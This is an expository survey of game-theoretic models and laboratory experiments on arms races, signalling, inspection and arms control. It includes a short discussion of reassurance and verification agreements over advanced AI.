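Heller and Kuzmics (2021), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, choose among equilibria with talk by requiring them to be communication-proof. An equilibrium is communication-proof if, after the players have exchanged messages, further talk could not move them to another equilibrium that some types would prefer and none would find worse.

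In one of their examples, two pedestrians meet, each with a private preference for passing on the left or the right. Both get nothing if they collide. In every communication-proof equilibrium of their main model, players always coordinate, and they choose the side they both prefer if there is one. They reveal which side they prefer but not how strongly. If their preferences differ, they may follow a convention, such as passing on the left, or use a joint lottery.

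This result does not carry over to arms races. A pedestrian who is about to go left wants the other to go left too and has no reason to lie, whereas a government that is about to arm still wants its rival to refrain, so it has a reason to lie. Heller and Kuzmics also assume that a player's preferred joint outcome involves the action that player would choose if the rival were equally likely to take either action. In the example, 62 per cent of governments violate this assumption, because they prefer mutual restraint but would arm if the odds were even. Heller and Kuzmics show that when such types exist, equilibria in which players fail to coordinate can also be communication-proof.

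The three-group code also depends on messages revealing something about how strong a government's preferences are. Fairly tough and normal governments both like mutual restraint best, and they send different messages only because arming costs them different amounts.

Their test, applied strictly, exposes another weakness in the code. When one government says Hawk and the other says Dove, both are supposed to arm. But both now know that the government that said Hawk is not a dominant-strategy hawk, and the chance that the other is one is only 0.35 per cent. It would also be an equilibrium for every type except dominant-strategy hawks to refrain from arming, and every type would prefer this to a race, so the two governments have good reason to reopen talks. But if governments expected talks to reopen, saying Hawk would win restraint from nearly every rival, and very tough governments would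 say it too. The code therefore works only if governments do arm after exchanging a Hawk and a Dove.

Baliga and Sjöström match the three strategies to historical cases. They describe Hitler's signing of the 1935 naval accord as insincerely dovish, and suggest that both sides may have been sincere in the 1963 test ban treaty. For the hawkish strategy, they cite Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases illustrate the strategies but are weak evidence for the equilibrium, because historians know how each case ended before they label it. Reagan's agreements also came after years of dealings, while the governments in the model each send only one message.

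### Outsiders who inflame or calm

Public statements can also come from people who do not decide whether to arm. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) adds an extremist to the game. He knows country A's cost of arming, perhaps because he is a political insider there, but he can only send a public message before A and B choose. Everyone knows whether he is a provocateur, who wants A to arm, or a pacifist, who wants A to refrain. Both types want B to refrain.

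The model includes both hawks and doves, and costs vary enough that there is only one equilibrium without talk. An earlier example fits these assumptions, with costs spread evenly from 0 to 1.25, d = 1 and µ = 0.05. Without an extremist, each government arms if its own cost is below 0.208.

With a provocateur present, B takes a provocation as a sign that A will arm, so B arms too unless it is a dove. A then faces an 80 per cent chance of an armed rival and arms if its cost of arming is 0.81 or less. Without a provocation, A arms only if its cost is 0.455 or less. A provocation therefore changes A's choice only when A's cost lies between 0.455 and 0.81. At any other cost, a provocation would only make B more likely to arm, so the provocateur stays silent. Provocations thus occur only when A will respond by arming, which makes B's expectation correct.

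His silence also does harm. If B hears nothing, it can infer that A's cost is not between 0.455 and 0.81, which leaves a 51 per cent chance that A will arm. B then arms at any cost up to 0.533. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which the detective learns something from a dog that did not bark.

In chicken, where expecting a rival to arm is a reason to refrain, only the pacifist has influence, not the provocateur. The pacifist speaks out when A would otherwise arm but will back down if it expects B to be aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström interpret this as a peace rally, citing the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. The rally emboldens B, which knows that A will now refrain. The table shows each extremist's effect in the earlier chicken example, with µ = 1 and d = 0.05.

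| | Neither arms | One arms alone | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no extremist | 69% | 28% | 3% |
| Stag hunt, provocateur | 20% | 42% | 38% |
| Chicken, no extremist | 30% | 50% | 21% |
| Chicken, pacifist | 28% | 60% | 12% |

In the stag hunt, every type of both governments would be better off without the provocateur, even A's hawks, who like weapons as he does but face an armed rival more often because of him. In chicken, the pacifist makes A worse off and B better off. The chance that both arm falls in this example, but B alone becomes much more likely to arm, so Baliga and Sjöström do not conclude that pacifists are generally good for peace.

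In each game, one type of extremist has no influence because he would always send the same message. A pacifist in a stag hunt, for instance, wants both sides to refrain. Calming B also calms A, so the pacifist would send the calming message whatever A's cost, and B could learn nothing from it.

Neither government can ignore a provocateur on its own, because each expects the other to respond to him. They might agree to ignore him together, but Aumann's objection applies again. Every type wants its rival to calm down, so a government that appeals for calm may still be planning to arm. A leader who does not react may also look weak. Baliga and Sjöström cite Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because of the hostage crisis in Iran. If B's leader gains more than d − µ in popularity by arming after a provocation, then under some further conditions on costs the aggressive response is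 the only equilibrium.

Baliga and Sjöström apply the model to relations between India and Pakistan. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Musharraf of Pakistan moved troops to the Afghan border and tried to suppress militant groups. In December, militants whom they describe as sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI, attacked the Indian parliament. India mobilised for war, and Musharraf moved his troops to the Indian border. Baliga and Sjöström interpret the attack as moderately good news about Pakistan's leaders, because the ISI would not have needed to provoke a conflict if it had thought them determined to fight over Kashmir. That inference depends on what the ISI knew and wanted, which outsiders can only guess. An attack is also not cheap talk, but Baliga and Sjöström show that the equilibrium survives costly provocation if the cost to the provocateur is not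 too high.

Having a provocateur in each country is not necessarily worse than having one in only one country. The message from B's provocateur gives A information about B, which can make A harder to frighten. In the stag hunt example, though, the second provocateur lowers the chance that neither side arms from 20 to 15 per cent.

The provocateur and the three-group code both work by separating governments with intermediate costs from the rest. The code separates fairly tough governments, through which fear would otherwise spread to milder ones. The provocateur singles out mild governments that would have refrained and whose presence would have reassured B. In the 2012 model the two governments cannot send messages of their own, and Baliga and Sjöström say it is not known how far such messages would help them defeat a provocateur.

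## Costly restraint, repeated dealings and inspection

Cheap talk helps only when hawks are rare, because a hawk can promise peace as easily as anyone else. The governments in the 2004 game also cannot show their intentions by giving something up, never meet the same rival again, and must choose before seeing what the other side has built. Real governments can sometimes escape these limits through costly restraint, repeated dealings and inspection, respectively.

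### What a build-up reveals

Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, asked when one state's build-up should make another more afraid. Kydd showed that such suspicion can grow even between states that reason correctly. Many writers had blamed it on psychological bias.

His states are either greedy or security seekers, and security seekers would fight only out of fear. Each state first receives a private intelligence report, more likely right than wrong, on whether its rival is greedy. A state with a favourable report is trusting, and one with an unfavourable report is fearful. Each state then chooses whether to build weapons and whether to attack. If there is no war, each sees whether the other has built weapons and decides again whether to attack. Striking first brings an advantage, without which two security seekers would have no reason to fight.

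Suppose that 20 per cent of states are greedy, that greedy states always build, and that intelligence reports are right 80 per cent of the time. The table shows the probability that a security seeker should assign to its rival being greedy.

| | Trusting state | Fearful state |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rival acts | 6% | 50% |
| After a build-up, if all security seekers build | 6% | 50% |
| After a build-up, if only fearful security seekers build | 24% | 83% |
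| After a build-up, if no security seekers build | 100% | 100% |

A build-up should therefore raise fear only if some security seekers would have held back. If they would all have built anyway, the new weapons are no evidence of intentions. In one of Kydd's equilibria, trusting security seekers don't build, which proves they are not greedy, so suspicion can fall as well as rise.

The estimates also depend on whether a state realises that its rival may be afraid of it. In the example, a security seeker knows that one in five security-seeking rivals has received a false report about it and may be building out of fear. A government that thinks everyone knows it is harmless will overlook this possibility, much as Acheson did when he treated alarm at the North Atlantic Treaty as a sign of guilt.

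### Restraint that a greedy state would not copy

Restraint reveals a state's intentions only if a greedy state would lose too much by imitating it. Kydd points out that a concession with no military value is cheap talk, which a greedy state would readily copy, while one with too much value would endanger a security seeker. A useful concession has a military value between these extremes.

Suppose, for example, that a security seeker is considering scrapping some of its missiles. It would lose 1 if it scrapped them all and its rival turned out to be greedy, which it thinks is 20 per cent likely. Reassuring the rival would save it 0.12 in future arms spending, so it is willing to scrap up to 60 per cent of its missiles, at which point its expected loss is also 0.12 (0.2 × 0.6). A greedy state, which wants its missiles for conquest, would lose 0.5 by scrapping them all but could gain 0.2 by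 catching a reassured rival off guard. It would therefore imitate cuts of up to 40 per cent, at which point its loss is also 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4). Only a security seeker would cut between 40 and 60 per cent, so a cut of that size identifies it.

If the security seeker thought its rival 40 per cent likely to be greedy, it would risk a cut of at most 30 per cent, which is small enough for a greedy state to copy. No cut it would risk could then reassure its rival, so costly restraint can fail where fear is already high. But if avoiding the race saved 0.18 instead of 0.12, the security seeker would accept a cut of up to 45 per cent, which would make reassurance possible again. Kydd likewise finds that states facing high costs of arms racing and war are especially likely to refrain to show good intentions, as are weak states.

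A costly signal can also stop the contagion in the arming game. In the example with costs spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, d = 1 and µ = 0.05, everyone arms. Suppose each government can first make a public sacrifice, such as closing a useful base. If its rival then refrains instead of arming, a hawk gains only µ, or 0.05, because it still pays for its own weapons. A coordination type gains c, which is more than 0.05, because it no longer needs to arm.

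There is a 6.25 per cent chance that the rival is a hawk and will arm regardless, so the hawk's expected gain is just under 0.047. A sacrifice of 0.047 slightly exceeds that gain, so hawks would not make it, but almost every coordination type would. If both governments make the sacrifice, each knows that the other is not a hawk and can safely refrain from arming. Neither side arms in 88 per cent of meetings, compared with 41 per cent under the three-group code for cheap talk. The average loss, including the sacrifice, falls from 0.4 to about 0.07.

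This outcome still depends on shared expectations, because if governments expect their rivals to ignore the sacrifice, none will make it and all will arm. The required sacrifice also grows with the temptation to arm alone. If µ is 0.3, the sacrifice must be about 0.19, and only 39 per cent of pairs avoid arming. Once µ reaches 0.8, every government is a hawk, so there are no other types for a sacrifice to distinguish.

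### Promises about a more powerful future

This last problem is acute if one state expects to become far stronger than the rest. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply costly signals to the possibility that the United States will develop AI systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks well before other countries do. Some writers think this could give it a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way in every sphere indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that this is certain or even possible, but fear of it might lead an adversary to start a preventive war. They ask how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use such power to threaten their survival.

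One obstacle is the power shift problem. Costs that seem large today may be small compared with what a dominant state could gain later. An aggressive government could therefore feign restraint, wait until it had the advantage and then break its word.

Patell and Guest consider "tying hands", in which a government arranges to face a penalty only if it breaks a promise. For example, an American president might publicly pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, knowing that breaking the pledge could damage their reputation. For the pledge to reassure, the penalty must exceed what even a very aggressive American government would expect to gain from breaking it. But American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seems to benefit. Other governments usually punish broken promises in later dealings, but a state with overwhelming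 power may have little to fear from those governments.

Patell and Guest call the other obstacle the type shift problem. Most signalling models assume that a state's intentions stay fixed, but leaders and their aims change, as Jervis had noted. Patell and Guest add that overwhelming power might itself corrupt a government that had been sincere. Suppose a signal proves that today's government is peaceful, but each year there is a 5 per cent chance that an aggressive one will replace it. The chance of this happening within ten years is about 40 per cent. In the first arming example, a 37 per cent chance of facing an armed rival was enough to make a state arm.

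As an alternative, Patell and Guest propose a foreclosure guarantee, an action that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten an adversary's survival. The guarantee would not need to reveal anything about intentions. In the arming game, it would correspond to lowering µ until even an aggressive government had little to gain by arming alone. Patell and Guest discuss writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications for AI models' behavior, and using hardware to prevent the development of systems with certain capabilities. They regard some of the potentially stronger mechanisms as speculative because these depend on technology that does not yet exist.

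They think restraint would be easier to demonstrate if adversaries had realistic doubts. An adversary might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would get one, or that the United States would misuse it. It might also expect to catch up, in which case a guarantee would only need to last until then. In these cases, modest reassurance could be enough to prevent a war, but it is hard to say how much would be needed, since nobody knows what an adversary would accept.

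### The fear of setting off a race

In the 2004 game, each government chooses only once, so a government that arms alone never faces a response. Balsgaard's doctoral thesis, *Arms Races and War* (University of Copenhagen, 2016), repeats the same game indefinitely. Each government still fears being left behind, but arming may now also provoke a peaceful rival into arming, which leaves both worse off.

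Balsgaard finds an equilibrium in which governments cooperate only if their rivals do. It resembles the grim trigger strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then never cooperates again.

Suppose that the arming game with evenly spread costs is played every year. Each government values next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's, and refrains until its rival arms, then arms every year. A hawk with a cost of 0.03 would gain 0.02 in the first year by arming alone. It would then lose 0.03 in every later year of the race, a loss worth 0.27 today, so it refrains. Only governments with costs below 0.005 would now arm against a rival they expected to refrain. Other governments' fear of them raises the cutoff only to about 0.0057. As a result, 99.3 per cent of types refrain, whereas all of them arm in the one-off game.

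The example also assumes that a government caught unarmed loses d for only one year and then arms as well. If inferiority meant conquest, the government would have no chance to respond. Impatience weakens the effect too. If each government valued next year's payoff at only 20 per cent of this year's, the contagion would again spread to every type. Universal arming remains an equilibrium however patient governments are.

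Balsgaard's most surprising result is that doves, who reduce arming in the one-off game, make cooperation less likely in the repeated game, because they never punish a government that arms. If we ignore the small chance that its rival arms first, a government with a cost of 0.01 finds arming worth −0.05 against a rival that will respond, but 0.4 against a dove, since it can enjoy its superiority every year. The government therefore refrains if no rivals are doves, but arms if one in five is, because arming is then worth 0.04 on average. Balsgaard concludes that states should be wary of promising never to acquire nuclear weapons whatever others do.

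Balsgaard also suggests that the fear of setting off a race helps to explain why so few countries acquired nuclear weapons after the Second World War. The 2004 model alone would predict many more. But he also discusses a model by Debs and Monteiro in which the threat of preventive war deters states from building nuclear weapons. Both explanations are consistent with the historical record, so we cannot tell from the number of nuclear states which fear restrained the others.

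### How mistakes start and end conflicts

A strategy that punishes a rival for arming depends on seeing correctly what the rival has done. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study a game in which observation is unreliable. States are either normal or bad, and bad states always act aggressively. A peaceful act has a small chance of looking aggressive to the other side, but an aggressive act never looks peaceful.

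Suppose that 5 per cent of states are bad, normal states act peacefully, and observers mistake 5 per cent of peaceful acts for aggressive ones. A state that thinks it has seen aggression should put the chance that its rival is bad at 51 per cent. It may well respond with aggression, although almost half of such alarms are false. If only 1 per cent of peaceful acts look aggressive, the chance that the rival is bad rises to 84 per cent, so fewer of the resulting conflicts are mistakes. Using a one-off game, Kydd similarly expected tragic spirals between security seekers to be a small share of observed conflicts, especially as information improved.

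Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that this need not hold when states deal with each other repeatedly. Even if mistakes become extremely rare, tragic conflicts can remain quite likely, partly because small risks accumulate. With a 1 per cent chance of a misreading in each period, the chance of at least one reaches 50 per cent within about 70 periods. If a single mistake can start a very long conflict, better intelligence may mostly delay the conflict.

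They use "spiral" for a long conflict that follows from one misreading, "trap" for a spiral that never ends, and "cycle" for a pattern in which spirals keep returning after long periods of peace. A spiral can continue without either side learning anything new about the other, because a normal state that expects aggression also acts aggressively and so looks the same as a bad state.

Escalation can end when one side acts peacefully and the other recognizes the act as peaceful. In the model, bad states never act peacefully and observers never mistake aggression for peace, so an act that looks peaceful proves that the state is normal. Its rival can then respond peacefully if it expects the peace to continue. In reality, a peaceful gesture is weaker evidence, because an aggressor might make one to deceive its rival.

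Trust is also harder to restore if these readings are private, since a state that makes a peaceful gesture may still expect aggression and prepare for it. Conflict can return even after two states have each learned that the other is normal. If one sees what looks like an aggressive act, it may conclude that its rival has misread something and is retaliating. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this uncertainty about the other side's perceptions "misunderstanding" and think earlier research neglected it.

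They give the example of the dispute between the United States and China over Taiwan. At the 2022 Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference, the American defence secretary said that his country's policy had not changed but that China's had. The Chinese defence minister said that Taiwanese independence forces and outsiders were changing the status quo, and that China would fight to the end if Taiwan seceded. The Americans took the vow to fight as an escalation, while the Chinese saw it as a restatement of existing policy. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, most Americans thought the trip was consistent with the status quo, but China saw it as a significant escalation.

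### When doubt protects a weak state

Inspection may help prevent such mistakes by showing governments what weapons a rival has, although it cannot reveal what the rival intends to do with them. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström describe a case in which more openness leads to more violence.

A small country, B, chooses how much to invest in weapons of mass destruction, and a larger investment is more likely to succeed. A large country, A, can see the investment but not whether it has succeeded. B can then prove the result, either by showing its weapons or by letting inspectors confirm that it has none. Finally, A decides whether to attack B.

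A may be fearful or greedy. If it is fearful, it wants peace but worries that B's weapons could reach terrorists, so it attacks if it thinks B is probably armed. If it is greedy, it wants B's natural resources, so it attacks if it thinks B is probably unarmed. If B knew that A was fearful, it would invite inspectors whenever it had no weapons, and A could take a refusal as a sign that B was armed. If B knew that A was greedy, it would show any weapons it had, and A could conclude from B's silence that it had none. B can therefore hide whether it is armed only if it doesn't know whether A is fearful or greedy.

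Suppose a greedy A attacks if it puts the chance that B is armed below 30 per cent, and a fearful A attacks if it puts the chance above 60 per cent. If B chooses a programme with a 40 per cent chance of success and keeps the result secret, neither kind of A will attack. B gains nothing by revealing the result, since a fearful A might attack if B is armed, and a greedy A might attack if B is unarmed.

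Now suppose inspections are compulsory and there is a 70 per cent chance that A is greedy. The same programme leads to an attack 54 per cent of the time. If B enlarges the programme until it has a 90 per cent chance of success, the risk of attack falls to 34 per cent. Compulsory inspections thus give B a reason to enlarge its weapons programme.

Secrecy doesn't always keep the peace, however. If a fearful A attacked whenever it thought B was more than 20 per cent likely to be armed, any programme large enough to deter a greedy A would provoke a fearful A to attack. B might still prefer secrecy, but it could not eliminate the risk of attack.

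Iraq under Saddam Hussein shows why a state might keep its rivals unsure about its weapons, and why doing so is dangerous. According to *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008), Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and Saddam seems to have chosen ambiguity both times. He told his inner circle that the weapons were gone but refused to dispel doubts abroad, because he thought that doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. In 2003 the United States invaded with the stated aim of disarming Iraq.

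### When inspections encourage arming

The 2008 paper develops the idea into a fuller model in which A cannot see whether B has invested. A small share of possible Bs are "crazy", meaning they might share their weapons with terrorists, and no inspection can identify them. A can be a dove, which does not want to attack an unarmed B; a hawk, which attacks whether or not it thinks B is armed; or an opportunist, which attacks an unarmed B but would leave a normal, armed B alone.

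Even an armed B may want secrecy here, because revealing its weapons could make A think B is crazy. The model therefore has an equilibrium in which B never reveals anything, as well as one in which A always learns the truth. In the second, B always tries to arm, since opportunists would attack if they found it unarmed. Secrecy reduces B's need for real weapons, because doubt about whether B is armed deters some opportunists.

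Suppose that B loses 1 if it is attacked while unarmed and 0.05 if it is attacked while armed, and that a weapons programme succeeds half the time. There is a one in ten chance that B is crazy. A loses an extra 1 if it attacks an armed B. If A leaves an armed B alone, it loses 0.5 if B is normal and 3 if B is crazy. A's gain from attacking an unarmed B is equally likely to be any value from −0.25 to 0.3. The effect of secrecy then depends on how much the programme costs B.

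| Cost of B's programme | How secrecy affects arming by a normal B | Which types of A benefit from secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | No effect: it always tries to arm | None, and some opportunists lose |
| 0.15 to 0.19 | Arms less often | Doves and hawks, but not all opportunists |
| 0.19 to 0.25 | Arms less often | All |
| Above 0.25 | It would stay unarmed under full disclosure | None |

At a cost of 0.21, the chance that B acquires weapons is 50 per cent with full disclosure and 36 per cent with secrecy. Every type of A is better off with secrecy, and so is a normal B. But secrecy also raises the chance of an attack from 32 to 44 per cent, because some opportunists attack without knowing whether B is armed. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, by contrast, secrecy could prevent an attack altogether.

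These results depend on A being unable to promise credibly that it will leave an unarmed B alone. If it could, B could safely admit inspectors and would not need weapons to deter A. Baliga and Sjöström describe A's decision to forgo inspections as a substitute for that promise, since A cannot easily exploit a weakness it has not discovered.

They also find an equilibrium in which A uses cheap talk to say whether it wants inspections. Only opportunists in the middle of the range demand them, because only they would use the results to decide whether to attack. Doves and hawks both send a conciliatory message to discourage B from arming. If hawks are too common relative to doves, B no longer trusts the message and the equilibrium no longer exists.

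Inspectors in the model never make mistakes and cost very little, so the argument against inspections does not depend on poor detection. The argument does not apply when weapons are so expensive that B would stay unarmed even without secrecy. In that case, Baliga and Sjöström agree with the usual view that A should want inspections.

### Showing enough without showing too much

Inspection can also endanger a state that has weapons and is complying with a treaty. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) note that two states could save a great deal of money by agreeing on the outcome that an arms race would produce, yet they seldom do. They argue that the main obstacle is monitoring, because a state must reveal enough to assure its rival that it is complying, but not so much that it puts its own security at risk.

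Suppose a treaty allows each side ten missile launchers, each at a secret site, and a state that cheats would hide a forbidden weapon at one of them. It gains 3 if the weapon stays hidden and loses 2 if inspectors find it. Inspectors who visit six sites at random have a 60 per cent chance of finding the weapon, which is just enough to remove the expected gain from cheating. But they also learn where six launchers are. If the state needs at least five hidden launchers to be sure of retaliating after a surprise attack, it can allow at most five visits, which is too few to remove that gain.

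A harsher penalty for cheating could make an agreement possible. If the penalty were 3 instead of 2, five visits would be enough. A state could also allow more visits if its launchers could survive an attack by a rival that knew where they were.

In this example, neither state wants to cheat under an agreement with six visits, and both might prefer that agreement to a race. But they cannot reach it, because the information that would build trust would also help an attacker. *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, the Belfer Center's notice for a seminar by Vaynman, describes the broader danger that monitoring may expose targets or capabilities the agreement does not cover.

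Coe and Vaynman test the argument against history, including the arms control negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Their online appendix documents those talks further and shows that the main results hold when both sides can arm. Negotiations are hard to interpret as evidence, however, because a government that wants to keep arming can use the danger of espionage as an excuse. Its objection to inspectors therefore does not prove that it would have signed if inspections had been safer.

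Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues, according to the New Books Network, that uncertainty caused by social unrest or changes of leadership can make arms control possible. This complicates the type shift problem, in which the prospect of a new government makes promises less credible, because political change may also give rivals a reason to negotiate new agreements.

Inspection is also harder when a technology has both military and civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to limit costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian applications. Proposals to limit AI face this problem because a data centre can serve either purpose.

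In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) propose an international agreement, backed by a verification regime, not to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would risk war, loss of control and an extreme concentration of power at home. They conclude that informed and rational states are in effect playing a stag hunt.

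They think verification could work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy, and they say verification has succeeded under those conditions before. Their description fits a standalone, state-run project better than the present industry. Patell and Guest observe that private companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI, and several American developers openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Inspectors might then have to distinguish a forbidden project from a commercial one that used similar chips and staff.

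Telling inspectors where data centres and chip factories are could also help a rival attack them, which Katzke and Futerman warn a frightened rival might do. But they think a project of the necessary size would probably be impossible to keep secret, in which case revealing its location would add little danger. To verify an agreement, however, inspectors would also need to know what the computers were doing, and a state might be much less willing to reveal that to a rival.

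## What experiments and past arms races show

The theorems describe how rational governments would behave if their costs and beliefs took a certain form. Evidence about how people behave comes from laboratory experiments and past arms races. Experimenters can set the payoffs and control what each participant knows. For past arms races, archives sometimes show what each side believed about the other.

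There is a good deal of evidence on whether people arm because they fear a hidden aggressor, but very little on whether this fear spreads, so that even people who had little to fear from the aggressors alone end up arming. Testing whether it spreads requires players with different private costs, and a comparison between a population that has enough players at each level of cost for the fear to spread and one that doesn't.

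### Attacking with nothing to gain

In 2014 the economists Klaus Abbink and Thomas de Haan published an experiment, the first-strike game, that removes greed as a reason to attack. Two players earn money over a series of rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses almost everything, while the attacker gains only protection from a later attack. Khan (2017) reports in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict* that their four versions of the game separated spite, fear of spite and trust, and that players showed little spite but considerable fear of it.

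In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) report that this fear led up to 80 per cent of players to attack. They added weapons to the game and paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned a few dollars from a lottery, could buy one "rocket" for AU$1, and could pay AU$1.50 to attack. An attacker with more rockets than the other player wiped out the victim's earlier earnings and 90 per cent of the later ones. An attacker with fewer rockets destroyed only themselves, and an attack between equally armed players destroyed both. In the last round, players could attack but could not earn money or buy rockets.

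Rational players who cared only about money would never buy a rocket. An attack in the last round costs AU$1.50 and earns the attacker nothing, so nobody would attack then or need a rocket for that round. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

The students behaved quite differently. The table shows the results of four versions of the game, with spending per player out of a possible AU$12.

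| Version | Pairs | Pairs with an attack | Average spent on rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 29 | 45% | AU$7.22 |
| Players cannot see each other's rockets | 29 | 10% | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% | AU$2.43 |
| Same head start, with trade | 26 | 27% | AU$3.27 |

After the experiment, 82 per cent of rocket buyers in the first two versions said they had wanted insurance against an attack, and fewer than 5 per cent said they had wanted to attack. These answers suggest that there were few hawks and many frightened coordination types, though players may have preferred to describe themselves as defensive. The risk of attack was also substantial. In the first version, one player got ahead in 17 pairs and attacked in 13 of them, nine times at the first opportunity.

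Many of these attackers may also have been afraid, since destroying a rival removes the threat and saves the cost of further rockets. However, three of the 13 attacks came in the final round, when an attack could no longer protect anyone. The players who made them are the closest in the experiment to dominant-strategy hawks.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will arm, and even attack, when they have nothing material to gain. It does not test whether fear spreads to less aggressive players, because a rocket cost every player the same and the experimenters did not vary how aggressive the players were.

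Hiding the number of rockets greatly reduced attacks, which is consistent with theories in which doubt about a rival's strength can deter an attack. But players spent about as much on rockets as before, although they rarely needed the protection.

The results for unequal players fit less well with Chassang and Padro i Miquel's finding that inequality can keep the peace. A head start of half a rocket made attacks more common. But in seven of the nine pairs that stayed peaceful, the players ended up at least one and a half rockets apart, so a wide gap may be safer than a narrow one. The comparison isn't a fair one, because every pair began half a rocket apart and nine of the 21 attacks came in the first round, before the gap could widen.

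Trade gave players a further reason to keep their rivals active. In the version with trade, players could bargain over AU$7 each round, and they nearly always agreed to split it equally. The share of pairs with an attack fell from 70 to 27 per cent, but spending on rockets did not fall.

### A direct test of the contagion

Khan ran the 2004 arming game as a laboratory experiment, replacing the continuous range of costs with a few types that had different payoffs. Each of the 160 participants played once against an anonymous opponent. The multiplier condition held for half of the participants, so that the only equilibrium was for every type to arm, and failed for the other half. Within each half, half the pairs could exchange free-form messages before choosing, which gave four groups of 20 pairs.

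If fear spreads as it does in the theorem, more players should have armed when the condition held. Among pairs that could not talk, Khan found no significant difference in how many armed. The most direct evidence on the second claim therefore does not support it.

The result is not strong evidence against the theory either. Each group made only 40 choices. If the true rates of arming were 50 and 70 per cent, an experiment of this size would miss the difference about half the time. The theory also allows for similar results in both groups, because universal arming can remain an equilibrium when the multiplier condition fails. Players who expected their rivals to arm could reasonably have armed in either group.

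The participants also had no chance to learn from experience. Khan describes a global game experiment by Antonio Cabrales and colleagues in which behaviour in the baseline version matched the theory only after about 50 periods, apparently because players learned. A unique equilibrium may therefore describe experienced players better than beginners in coordination games with private information. Governments rarely face the same decision often enough to gain that kind of experience.

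Khan's results on communication are harder to interpret. According to the thesis's abstract, communication reduced aggressive choices even when the multiplier condition held, which would agree with Baliga and Sjöström's theorem on cheap talk. But according to the introduction to the same chapter, participants armed more often when they could talk. Even if the abstract is right, free-form messages might have reduced aggression by creating goodwill rather than through the three-group code.

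Two more experiments by Khan tested the model in which an outside extremist provokes a conflict. In some versions, more players chose the aggressive action after a third party made a recommendation, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Khan suggests that players may have ignored the recommendations, or may have cared about equality or the joint outcome as well as their own payoffs.

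### How many steps people reason through

When costs are evenly spread from 0 to 0.8, a government with a cost close to the maximum arms only after eight layers of reasoning about its rival's rationality. Few people in experiments reason that far. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked players to pick a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. Unlimited reasoning leads to 0, but most first choices were consistent with only one or two steps of reasoning from a starting guess of 50.

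Kneeland's *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (2015) measured such beliefs more directly. In its experiment, 93 per cent of subjects chose rationally, and 71 per cent also acted as though they believed others were rational. Only 44 per cent also acted as though they believed that others believed others were rational, and 22 per cent went at least one layer further. In the arming game, those 22 per cent could follow the contagion through at least its fourth round, when it has reached only a third of all types.

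Whether limited reasoning prevents the race depends on what people assume before they start to reason. The table compares a player who first assumes that the rival will refrain with one who first thinks the rival equally likely to arm or refrain. It uses the same example, with d = 1 and µ = 0.05.

| Steps of reasoning | Types that arm if the player first assumes restraint | Types that arm if the player first assumes even odds |
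|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25% | 66% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 84% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 100% |
| 4 | 33.0% | 100% |

Among people who stop after three steps of reasoning, those who start from trust will usually refrain from arming, while those who start from even odds will arm however much arming costs. The initial level of suspicion therefore matters more than the number of steps. The theorem can leave that level unspecified because it assumes that reasoning can continue indefinitely.

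In the rocket game, long reasoning would have led to peace. Players had to work back from the final round to see that rockets were pointless, and few behaved as if they had. Abbink and colleagues suggest that state leaders with expert advisers might come closer to the rational outcome, but they also cite Robert Aumann's warning that even a tiny departure from common knowledge of rationality can change what rational players do. Better advisers could make an arms race less likely in a game like this one but more likely in the arming game.

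### Whether restraint reassures people

Kydd argued that a peaceful state can prove its intentions by taking a risk that a greedy state would not take. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested a later version of his model in a laboratory. Each player is either benign or hostile, and only that player knows which. Each pair plays two rounds, and the second has higher stakes, so a player can use the first to test the partner.

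In their example, a benign player gets 2 if both players cooperate, 1 from exploiting a cooperative partner, 0 if neither cooperates, and −1 from being exploited. A hostile player gets 2 from exploiting a partner and 1 if both cooperate. In a single round, a benign player would cooperate only if the partner was at least 50 per cent likely to be benign.

An earlier round can help players who trust each other less than this, provided its stakes lie in the middle range where only benign players cooperate. With these payoffs, that range is 0.8 to 4 times the stakes of the second round at 40 per cent trust, 0.4 to 0.67 times at 20 per cent, and 0.2 to 0.25 times at 10 per cent. The range narrows as trust falls but never disappears, which is why Kydd concluded that benign states can reassure each other however little trust they start with.

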